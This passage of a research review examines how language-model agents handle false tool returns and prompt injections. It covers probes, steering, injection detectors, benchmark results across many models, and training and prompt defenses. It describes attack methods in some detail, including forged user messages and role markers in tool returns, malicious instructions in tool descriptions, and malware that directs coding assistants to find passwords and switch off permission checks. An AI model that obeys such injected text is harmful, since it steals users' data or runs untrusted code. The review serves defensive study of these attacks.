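In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a case where a model's internal information about an error seemed to make little difference to whether it recovered. They gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one. Their probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for types of error they had not been trained on. But among the problems with errors, the probe's score did not predict whether the model would recover (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance).

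That result alone could mean that the signal was equally strong in every corrupted problem, in which case its strength could not predict anything. In another test, Goel and colleagues had the models redo the suspect step. The probe then flagged 32–39% of problems, down from 96–100%, but accuracy did not rise to match. Without extended reasoning, the models also solved only 23–31% of error-free problems, so some may have failed for lack of skill even if they did use the information.

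A similar gap appears in medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 53 points, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the share of hazards caught also depends on the model's threshold for flagging a case. A model could rank every case correctly and still miss many hazards because its threshold is too high.

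### Steering along the probed signal

A more direct test is to change the signal inside the network and see whether behavior changes, as activation patching does. For each of its three models, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* calculated the average difference between activations after false returns and after correct ones, using 200 arithmetic problems. The researchers then added a multiple of that difference while the model worked on 100 other problems:

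new activation = old activation + α × g × u

Here u is the direction from correct to false, g is the average distance between the two groups along it, and α sets the strength. If the network uses this direction to judge returns, a positive α should make it rely on them less and a negative α more.

| Model | α | Adopted false value | Correct despite false returns | Correct with correct returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
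| Qwen3 30B | -0.25 | 86% | 3% | not measured |
| | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | +1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | -0.25 | 27% | 26% | not measured |
| | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | +1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | -0.25 | 46% | 31% | not measured |
| | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | +1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |

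Small changes either way along this direction had the expected effect on Qwen, which is some evidence that the network uses the information there. With small changes, Qwen adopted the false value 13 fewer times but gave only six more correct answers, because a model that rejects a false number still has to find the right one. With the change at full strength, Qwen almost never adopted the false value, but it also got 90% of the problems wrong when the tool was working properly.

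Gemma's rate of adopting false values hardly changed. Its accuracy fell when the researchers pushed it toward suspicion and rose when they pushed it away, the opposite of what a simple distrust signal would produce. GPT-OSS adopted 15 fewer false values at full strength, but the number of runs without a usable answer rose from 23 to 41. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore have been a failure to answer.

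With only 100 problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The researchers also steered at different layers from the ones they had probed, so the poor results for Gemma and GPT-OSS do not prove that the information the probes detected has no effect on those models' outputs.

### Noticing a request but not the forgery

Models can also register an injected instruction without resisting it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that a probe could detect an attack from Qwen3-4B's early layers, but that interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied. The attacks, which were meant to make a customer-service bot abandon its role, came in the query rather than in a disguised tool return.

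*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that reason before they act. The agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of the runs where it resisted. Part of the decision came after the agent read the injection. When reasoning was turned on, the share of variation in the outcome that was already settled at that point fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

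An agent can discuss an instruction at length without recognizing that a stranger wrote it, so the agent here may not have noticed the attack it complied with. The standard injection in these experiments posed as a message from the user. The agent therefore seemed to face two legitimate requests from the same person, and its reasoning may have weighed one against the other.

Role probes built by Ye and colleagues suggest that models often don't notice that an input is false. User-style text inside tool tags still registered mostly as the user's, from the early layers through the later ones. When the researchers attacked an agent with forged reasoning, the forgery averaged 84% on their measure of whether text registers as the model's own reasoning. The accompanying command averaged 51% on the measure for user text. They conclude that the model misperceives who is speaking, rather than simply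 disobeying the instruction hierarchy.

A network may detect an attack early on without identifying where the text came from. Ye and colleagues distinguish perceiving a role from recognizing a familiar attack. A model may have learned that requests for password files are suspicious and refuse them whoever seems to be asking. It would then fail on an attack unlike any in its training, because it had never identified the web page as the source of the request.

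### Checking the perceived speaker against the true one

A model's mistake about who is speaking is unusually easy to check, because the application knows which channel delivered each message. Ye and colleagues suggested that comparing the true role with the role a probe reads from the model might detect attacks, and Edelman and colleagues built a detector that does this.

The researchers first tried to detect injections by asking the model where text came from. They quoted part of a tool return and had the user ask, "Did I send this to you?" Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly in all 1,000 clean conversations and misattributed the text in all 1,000 conversations with a successful kind of injection, so their wrong answers exposed the attack. But when the researchers added a sentence to the injection telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to 0% for Gemma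 and 25% for Qwen. The method also requires extra model calls.

Their second method uses a probe on the model's activations. They trained the probe to predict whether each token belonged to a tool message, using whole conversations with the correct format but random tokens in place of words. Random text has no style, so the probe could learn only from the effects of the conversation's structure. The earlier role probes had been trained on single passages. The detector scores a tool return by the token that the probe rates least likely to come from a tool, rather than by an average, so an attacker cannot hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

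For both models, the detector flagged all of the injected conversations, including those with the added sentence, and none of the 1,000 clean ones. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.4%, so 10,000 clean tool returns might still trigger as many as 40 false alarms. In a broader test that included office tasks from AgentDojo, the probes caught over 99% of injections at a threshold that produced no false alarms. That threshold was chosen using the test data, so a deployed detector might do slightly worse.

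These probes outperformed both probes trained directly on injections and the best of more than 100 probes modeled on those of Ye and colleagues. The broader test counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. This is a fair test because the detector works by catching the model's mistake about who is speaking, and there may be no mismatch to find if the injection doesn't cause that mistake. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which developers who use a model through an online service usually lack.

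The two kinds of probe therefore support different conclusions about whether models accept false inputs or detect the error and use them anyway. After a false calculation, the activations distinguish the false number from a correct one, and some models output the right value before reporting the wrong one. For false facts that a model can check, the main need is to make it act on the errors it detects, or at least disclose them. It may still miss plausible false claims in documents. When an attacker forges the speaker, the activations often encode the forged identity, and the error appears only when software compares that identity with the application's own record. Telling such a model to obey only its user would not help, because it may already represent the attacker's text as the user's.

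## Do more capable models resist better?

A model that knows more and reasons more carefully should catch more of the false claims it reads. But as an agent, it might also be more likely to carry out a command that an attacker slips into its input, because these attacks depend on the model's ability to follow instructions and use tools, and more capable models are better at both.

"More capable" can mean a larger model in the same family, the same model with extended reasoning, or a newer generation. Comparisons between generations are the hardest to interpret, because developers usually change the safety training too. A newer model may resist attacks better because it was trained against them rather than because it is more capable.

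### Size, reasoning and false returns

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* allows five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family. The table gives each model's override rate, which is the share of its correct answers that it gave up for a plausible but false tool result. The larger model is listed first.

| Models compared | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
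| Qwen3, 235B and 30B | 66.4%, 75.2% | 21.4%, 21.5% | 34.0%, 52.2% |
| Qwen3 with thinking, 235B and 30B | 44.1%, 38.5% | 22.7%, 24.0% | 17.0%, 37.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31B and 12B | 48.6%, 69.8% | 14.1%, 49.0% | 14.9%, 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4, mini and nano | 66.0%, 76.4% | 19.1%, 31.3% | 49.1%, 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B and 20B | 69.6%, 74.9% | 14.4%, 33.0% | 59.2%, 55.5% |

The larger model gave up fewer correct answers in 12 of the 15 comparisons and more in two. Its average advantage was 8 points for search, 13 for the sub-agent and 9 for the code executor. These figures may understate the benefit of size, because the override rate counts only questions a model can answer unaided. A larger model can answer more of the difficult questions, and it may be less confident in those answers.

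Extended reasoning helped more than size did on search. It lowered the smaller Qwen model's override rate from 75.2% to 38.5%, and the model then kept more of its correct answers than one eight times its size did without reasoning. On arithmetic, reasoning raised both models' unaided accuracy by about 22 points and lowered their override rates by 15 to 17 points. It did not help with the sub-agent's summaries, where both override rates rose slightly.

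Knowing the right answer and sticking to it are partly separate abilities. Across the 14 models, those that answered more search questions unaided tended to give up fewer correct answers, with a correlation of about -0.6. For arithmetic, the correlation was only about -0.1. Gemma 4 12B solved 77.0% of the arithmetic problems unaided, fewer than any of the GPT models, but gave up far fewer of its correct answers than they did. The sample is small and covers only five companies, but the contrast suggests that a model's habit of checking a result matters more than its skill at arithmetic.

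The researchers also ran the search test on four frontier models, using 90 of the questions.

| Model | Correct unaided | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models resisted better than the original 14, which averaged 68.0% for adoption and 56.4% for overrides. But these models still repeated the false value about half the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the original 14, had lower rates than any of them on the full set of questions (41.1% for adoption and 21.3% for overrides). The override rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%, and the researchers counted a question as known after a single correct answer, so the known questions include some lucky guesses.

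### When skill helps the attacker

The best-known evidence that capability makes attacks easier comes from tests of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *MCPTox* (2025) hid malicious instructions in tool descriptions and tested 20 agents on tools from 45 real MCP servers. More capable models were often more susceptible, which the researchers attributed to their better instruction-following. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in under 3% of cases.

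More capable models may also be more likely to believe a tool's output. Wang and Vemuri report in *When the Tool Decides* (2026) that agents defer blindly to graph neural networks, which make predictions from linked data, and that agents built on stronger models defer more.

However, a high attack success rate can reflect competence as well as obedience:

attack success = chance the model tries to obey × chance it manages to

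Suppose a weak model always tries to obey a hidden command but completes the steps only half the time, for an attack success rate of 50%. A stronger model that tries only 60% of the time but always completes the steps has a rate of 60%, so it appears more vulnerable even though it tries to obey less often. A benchmark that counts only completed attacks doesn't show whether a model resisted an attack or failed to carry it out. Poor execution protects users today, but that protection disappears as models improve.

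Two Anthropic models from early 2026 show the same pattern, with the larger model more vulnerable. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports that attacks in browser tests without added safeguards succeeded 80.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 55.4% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models operated a computer with extended thinking on, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus and 12.0% against Sonnet. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more capable than either but failed in only one of 148 browser tests and 0.43% of the computer-use attempts, which suggests that capability by itself doesn't make models easier to steer.

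### Results from the newest models

Later Anthropic models don't show a steady relationship either. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly as vulnerable to attacks on agents as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with scores between theirs on coding and computer use. Results varied by test. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that in coding, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

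Opus 5 improved more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other part of Anthropic's safety tests for agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

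Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. It also says the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization "somewhat more readily than Opus 5". So a model can get better at ignoring injected commands while becoming more willing to accept claims it can't verify. An attacker could exploit that weakness by forging a note that says the user or a manager has approved something.

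In October 2026, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's model for paying users, resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, its model for free users, resisted 95.80%, according to OpenAI results reported by 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The article also reports that as OpenAI's models become more intelligent, they more often recognize that they are being tested, and that this vigilance sometimes leads them to mistake an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection.

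Companies' own figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, runs the same attacks on models from many companies. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserted attacks based on ones its researchers had found in practice. The attacks were designed to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or installing ransomware, and a program checked whether they succeeded.

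| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max, 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 39.0% | GLM-5.3, 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

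The four most resistant models all came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are also among the most capable. Among other developers' models, resistance did not consistently rise with capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly easier to attack than Kimi K3, while Grok's vulnerability fell by almost two-thirds between two versions. The small differences for Alibaba and Z.ai could be due to chance. The large changes in both directions suggest that resistance depends heavily on what a developer trains for.

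The margins of error, between 2 and 7 points, are probably too small. The published rates are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 scenarios run five times each, and repeating a scenario provides less information than running a new one. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, though that would not obviously favor one developer's models over another's.

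### Comparing an injection with the user's own request

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model would have refused the request from anyone. To separate such refusals from an ability to recognize strangers' text, Edelman and colleagues gave the model each malicious task in one part of AgentDojo twice, once directly from the user and once through a tool return that imitated a user's message in wording and formatting. Dividing the second success rate by the first shows how much of the user's authority the forgery obtained. This comparison also accounts for competence, since a model too weak to complete the task would fail both times.

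| Model | Obeyed when the user asked | Obeyed when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Opus 5 obeyed the forged message about as often as the real one. Its rate of 29.7% is lower than GPT-5.4's 47.8% because Opus 5 refuses more of these tasks, whoever asks. It also did worse than Opus 4.8, which obeyed injected requests less often and the user more often. Yet Anthropic's own tests had shown a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

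In a second set of tests, the researchers removed the malicious content. They wrote a pool of ordinary tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and drew both the user's task and the attacker's from it. Nothing about the attacker's request itself was suspicious, so a model could resist the attack only by identifying where the request came from. The attack succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time against every other model.

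These results assume an unusually powerful attacker. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker put any text into a tool return, with no characters filtered or escaped. A real application might remove text that resembles a role marker before the model sees it. Developers can also add detectors, and Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses probes to flag injected instructions for Opus 5. The high rates therefore describe the models without the defenses that products built on them may have.

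This helps reconcile the two sets of findings about Opus 5. Anthropic measured how often a range of attacks led to harm, whereas Edelman and colleagues measured whether the model treated one strong forgery as having the user's authority. A model can learn to refuse many suspicious requests and still fail the second test, because the forgery exploits the cues the model uses to identify its user. Once a model has mistaken the attacker for its user, greater skill doesn't help and may only make it carry out the attacker's request more reliably.

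### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A benchmark usually reports a model's average failure rate over a fixed list of attacks. An attacker needs only the one that works best:

benchmark score = average of s(a) over the attacks on the list

attacker's result = highest s(a) among the attacks they can find

Here s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds. A developer who trains a model to resist every attack on the list can reduce the list's average success rate to zero without changing the success rate of the strongest attack outside it. Fixed lists also favor new models, because researchers usually wrote the attacks to defeat older ones.

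In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The published attack success rates for most of them were near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

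Persistence alone can also defeat a model that usually resists. According to figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reported by VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

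If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made success almost certain. The slower rise means that some scenarios were easy to attack, while in others every attempt failed. A single average hides this difference, but a developer needs to know which situations are unsafe. The two final rates would fit 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, a small sample for a precise percentage.

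No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but some attacks might still work. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose at random, so this limit does not apply to someone who keeps looking for an attack that works.

Developers have responded by testing with attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore used self-play to train GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks, and made other models more robust using the attacks it found. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. However, OpenAI used the same method to train and test its GPT-6 models, so their scores of 96% to 97% may be a weaker guide to how well they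 resist an attacker who works differently.

PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks rely on outdated attacks, and describes its own benchmark as the only known one in which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. But it too reports results on the same scenarios for every model. An attacker who spent weeks on Gemini 4 Carbon alone might succeed considerably more often than 2.4% of the time.

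### Attacks on deployed agents

Demonstrations on real products show how these weaknesses combine with ordinary software. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected a malicious tool to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool supposedly added two numbers, but its description, which users normally don't read, also contained instructions for the model to open private files and include their contents in the call. The agent followed the instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not clearly show what data the agent was about to send.

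The attacker placed the command in the tool's description, where the model would normally find legitimate directions, so the attack did not require the model to mistake the tool for its user. A more capable agent that read descriptions more carefully would be safer only if it also checked whether adding two numbers could require private files.

More than a year later, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) tested a much stronger model in Anthropic's coding agent. The user asked only for a summary of a small software project. Text returned by the agent's tools gradually led it away from that request until it ran untrusted code without asking. In two of ten experiments, the agent inspected the code carefully and refused to run it, and in four, the safety classifiers intervened. In other runs, the agent only skimmed the code before running it.

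The researcher judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably. This matches the direction of Anthropic's figures, but the attack succeeded far more easily than a rate of 0.41% would suggest. Ten runs of one carefully developed attack cannot establish a general success rate, but they show what one determined person could achieve against a model that does well on average.

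Criminals have also used agents on their victims' machines. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. Security researchers found that the malware in them looked for AI coding assistants on the infected computer, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini assistant, and prompted them to search for files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to switch off the assistants' permission checks.

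The malware was already running on the computer and could give commands in the user's place, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The assistant received the request through the user's channel, with the correct label and nothing forged in the text. Its only defense would have been to find the request itself suspicious. A more capable assistant that failed to do so would have found more of the files.

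## Can training produce calibrated reliance?

One developer's successive models differ greatly in how easily an input misleads them, which suggests that training can change this. Most of that evidence concerns instructions the model should not have obeyed. When a tool may return false information, developers want a model that accepts fewer false results and stays just as accurate when the results are correct.

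Either goal is easy to reach alone. A model that ignored its search tool would never repeat a false result, and a model that copied every result would do well whenever the search worked. To weigh one goal against the other, suppose a change to the model lowers its adoption rate by a points and its accuracy on correct returns by c points, and let f be the share of returns that are false. If every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the change would raise overall accuracy when

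f > c / (a + c)

The real threshold is usually higher, because a model that rejects a false answer may give another wrong one. This is especially likely when the model performs poorly without the tool, as in some of the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### What the training data would need

If a tool is never wrong in training, nothing stops the model's trust in it from growing. Training data therefore need to include errors from that tool. But from errors alone, the model learns only how reliable the tool is on average. If it then lowers its trust in every output, it will lose accuracy on the correct ones, so it also needs cues to when the tool fails.

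Suppose a search tool is right 90% of the time, which on a four-option question justifies odds of 27 to 1 for the answer it names over each alternative. A fifth of its results come from sites that anyone can edit, and those are right 54% of the time, while the rest are right 99% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart should weight them at about 3.5 to 1 and 297 to 1. Say the model initially gives the correct answer 95% and a particular wrong answer 2%, and an editable site names the wrong one. The wrong answer then rises to 36% if the model uses the average weight, but only to 7% if it uses the weight for editable sites, and the model can still give the reliable results their full weight.

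Models can learn cues of this kind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned more from definitions marked with a tag that had been reliable in training. But an attacker will avoid any cue that gives a forgery away. Training on random errors teaches a model to spot random errors, so the training data also need forgeries chosen because they fool the model. Adversarial training therefore aims to lower the model's loss on the worst forgery instead of its average loss. Nobody can search every possible forgery, so in practice a second model looks for ones that fool the current version. This training can't help with a forgery that matches a genuine return in every respect the model can check.

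### Five recipes for resisting false search results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested whether standard post-training methods reduce the adoption of false search results. The researchers trained Qwen3 30B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B in four ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good examples. These were 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- SFT with recovery examples added 64 runs in which Qwen had resisted a false result.
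- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows a model two responses to the same input and makes the better one more likely. The researchers used 327 pairs, each with one response that resisted a false result and one that adopted it.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to one question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether the search results were true or false.

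They then tested each model on the 418 FreshQA questions from their main search experiment. Before training, accuracy when the search results were correct was 92.8% for Qwen, 94.5% for GPT-OSS and 95.5% for Gemma. When the results contained a plausible false answer, the models adopted it 83.1%, 68.8% and 67.2% of the time, respectively. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy after training, then the change in adoption rate, both in percentage points. A good training recipe would keep the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

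| Recipe | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | -1.2, -1.2 | -11.0, +12.1 | -7.2, -6.1 |
| SFT with recovery | -2.2, -4.5 | -8.9, +9.7 | -3.6, +4.4 |
| DPO | -1.7, -4.7 | -0.7, -1.4 | -0.2, -1.1 |
| GRPO | -0.7, -2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

DPO was the only recipe that lowered adoption in all three models. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, for Qwen, whose accuracy fell by 1.7 points. By the formula above, that trade is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of returns are false. GRPO preserved accuracy but raised adoption in two of the three models, though its effects on adoption were all within the margin of error. The only reductions in adoption that exceeded the margin were Qwen's with DPO and recovery examples and Gemma's with plain SFT, which lowered Gemma's accuracy by 7.2 points. One of those could still be due to chance, because there were twelve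 comparisons and no correction for their number.

Plain SFT is also a small test of the view that models learn to trust inputs that are reliable in training, because accepting the search result was right in every example. Adoption rose sharply in GPT-OSS, which is consistent with this view, but fell in Gemma and barely changed in Qwen. Qwen wrote all the examples, so GPT-OSS and Gemma were learning to imitate its style, which may be why they lost so much accuracy.

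In the fifth recipe, on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and is then trained to move its word probabilities toward a teacher model's. The researchers applied it to Gemma 4 12B with false search results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the training contexts.

| Share of false contexts | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption rate | Questions on which the false answer reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
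| Before training | 93.1% | 79.1% | 359 of 418 |
| 10% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 175 of 418 |
| 25% | 73.0% | 82.2% | 180 of 418 |
| 80% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 91 of 418 |

The last column shows how this training failed. With 80% false contexts, the model repeated the false answer on about 74 questions, down from about 284, but it was just as likely to repeat the false answer when it encountered it. The model had probably come to search less, or less well, and so lost the tool's benefits along with its risks.

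### Too little training, or the wrong kind?

The researchers limit their conclusion to the scales they tested, which were small. DPO made about 80 updates to the model. GRPO used 452 questions, each with one true and one corrupted set of results. Only 113 of the corrupted sets were of the kind used in the final test, where every relevant result supports the same plausible falsehood. The other corrupted sets had invented answers, answers to unrelated questions, or one false result among four true ones.

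GRPO also had few answers to compare. It gives each answer an advantage, which determines how much training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer in a group is wrong, each one's reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that group. The researchers sampled four answers per question. If each of Qwen's answers had an independent 83% chance of repeating the falsehood, all four would repeat it in 47% of groups. The true share on this kind of question was probably higher, because some questions are harder than others. Larger groups would contain a successful answer more often.

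Other design choices may matter as much as scale. The GRPO runs began after the search had finished, so the model could practice judging a result but not looking for a second source. For SFT, DPO and GRPO, the researchers trained only small adapters attached to the attention layers. Training only those layers had made Uzunoglu and colleagues' models follow misleading documents more often. A model may need changes elsewhere in the network to weigh its own knowledge against a false result.

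A larger experiment, *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), had better results. It trained Qwen3 8B and 32B with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, such as customer service and food delivery, with 64 runs per task. In some runs, a language model altered the tools' output by adding error messages, misleading information or irrelevant detail, or by cutting it short. In others, the simulated user was vague, inconsistent or long-winded. Training began with no noise. The software tracked the gap in success between clean and noisy runs of the same task, and when the gap fell below five points, it made the noise harder and more frequent, up to half of all runs. It also calculated advantages separately for the two groups, so that good noisy runs weren't penalized by comparison with easier clean ones.

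The table averages the success rates over six kinds of task.

| Model and training | Noisy tests | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no noise in training | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, noise in training | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, no noise in training | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, noise in training | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Here, training on faulty returns improved performance on noisy tasks without reducing it on clean ones. The results depended heavily on how the researchers mixed in the noise. On food-delivery tasks, the 8B model scored 21.5% in the noisy test with the full method and 16.0% after training without noise. When every training run contained noise, it scored only 13.25%, slightly above its 11.75% before any training, and its clean score also suffered. More corrupted data therefore doesn't always help, and scale alone can't explain the smaller study's weak results.

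Chen and colleagues measured task success, not how often agents adopted false information. Only one of their four kinds of tool noise was misleading, and an agent can improve by learning to retry after an error message, which doesn't help against plausible false information. Their noise was also random rather than chosen by an attacker. Nobody has shown that the same method would teach a model to reject a well-made forgery.

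### Instructions and labels

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested three added instructions on six models. The "Compare" instruction was to check the tool's return against the model's own knowledge and the task's requirements. "Verify" was to seek independent evidence with a substantially different query if the return conflicted with the model's knowledge. "Disclose" was to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which one the model had used. Each cell again gives the change in accuracy on correct returns, then the change in adoption of false ones.

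| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | -3.3, -5.3 | -4.5, -9.8 | +0.2, -9.0 |
| Verify | -0.1, -4.0 | +1.8, -4.0 | +0.1, -9.8 |
| Disclose | -0.9, -2.9 | -1.8, -1.0 | +0.1, -1.6 |

Comparing reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but by the earlier formula it would be worthwhile only if more than 38% of search results or 31% of sub-agent summaries were false. Verifying is the better default because it reduced adoption for all three tools with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, agents told to verify still adopted 70.0% of false search results and 30.4% of false program outputs.

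Results varied widely between the models in these averages. Almost all of the drop in search accuracy from comparing came from Qwen3 30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a point. Qwen also encountered the false answer on only about half as many questions as before, so the instruction may have led it to skip searches it needed. Telling GPT-5.4 nano to verify cut its adoption of false program outputs by 29.1 points but did not reduce its adoption of false search results.

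The test probably understates the value of verification. The researchers altered the results of every search, so an agent that followed the instruction and looked for independent evidence found the same falsehood. Agents in other experiments usually recovered when accurate sources remained.

*Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (Wang, 2025) reports much larger gains from a prompt with worked examples of cross-checking. On two sets of questions, the prompt raised accuracy under the most damaging attack by an average of 27.5 and 19.9 points, and in most cases it did not lower accuracy when all the references were sound. The worked examples may be more effective than an instruction alone. Cross-checking also requires reliable information to check against, which the altered searches did not provide.

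A tool's provider could instead label each result. *Agents' Overreliance* attached labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The adoption rate was 75.4% with no label, 70.3% when the label rated the result's reliability as low, and 74.9% when it rated it as high. Naming a source made little difference, with rates of 72.2% for Reuters and 71.1% for X. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear effect.

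The word "low" had more influence than a stated reliability of 0.10, but a drop of about five points is a weak response to a warning that a result is unreliable. The researchers labeled only false results, so it is unknown how much a "low" label would reduce accuracy on true ones. A label also helps only if the attacker can't write it. If the application reads the label from the web page, the attacker will set it to "high".

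### Training against one kind of forgery

Even when training teaches a model to resist one attack, that resistance may not extend to a different attack with the same goal. The small networks that Edelman and colleagues trained to resist misleading content became vulnerable to imitation markers instead, and forgeries that combined both cues remained effective throughout. The new training data did not require the networks to distinguish real markers from imitations. The first phase of training may even have encouraged them to rely on imitations, because its labeled conversations used ordinary tokens as markers.

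The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against forged content and the other against forged markers, and asked each copy who had sent a given piece of text. None of the forgeries in the test had appeared in training.

| Test | Before training | Trained on forged content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
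| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy made no errors on new examples of the kind of forgery it was trained on. Training on forged markers gave no resistance to forged content, and training on forged content gave only partial resistance to forged markers. A developer who tested only the kind of forgery used in training would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

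This experiment measured whether the model could name the sender, not whether an agent would obey the forgery. The researchers also did not train a copy on both kinds at once, and such a copy might well have passed every test in the table. They accept that future training could eliminate the attacks they studied, but they consider it brittle to keep adding edge cases, because this doesn't guarantee that the model learns the correct rule.

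### Instruction-hierarchy training since 2024

OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy shows how a developer can broaden such training. Wallace and colleagues prepared their conflicting instructions in advance. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning and generate the conflicts while the model trains.

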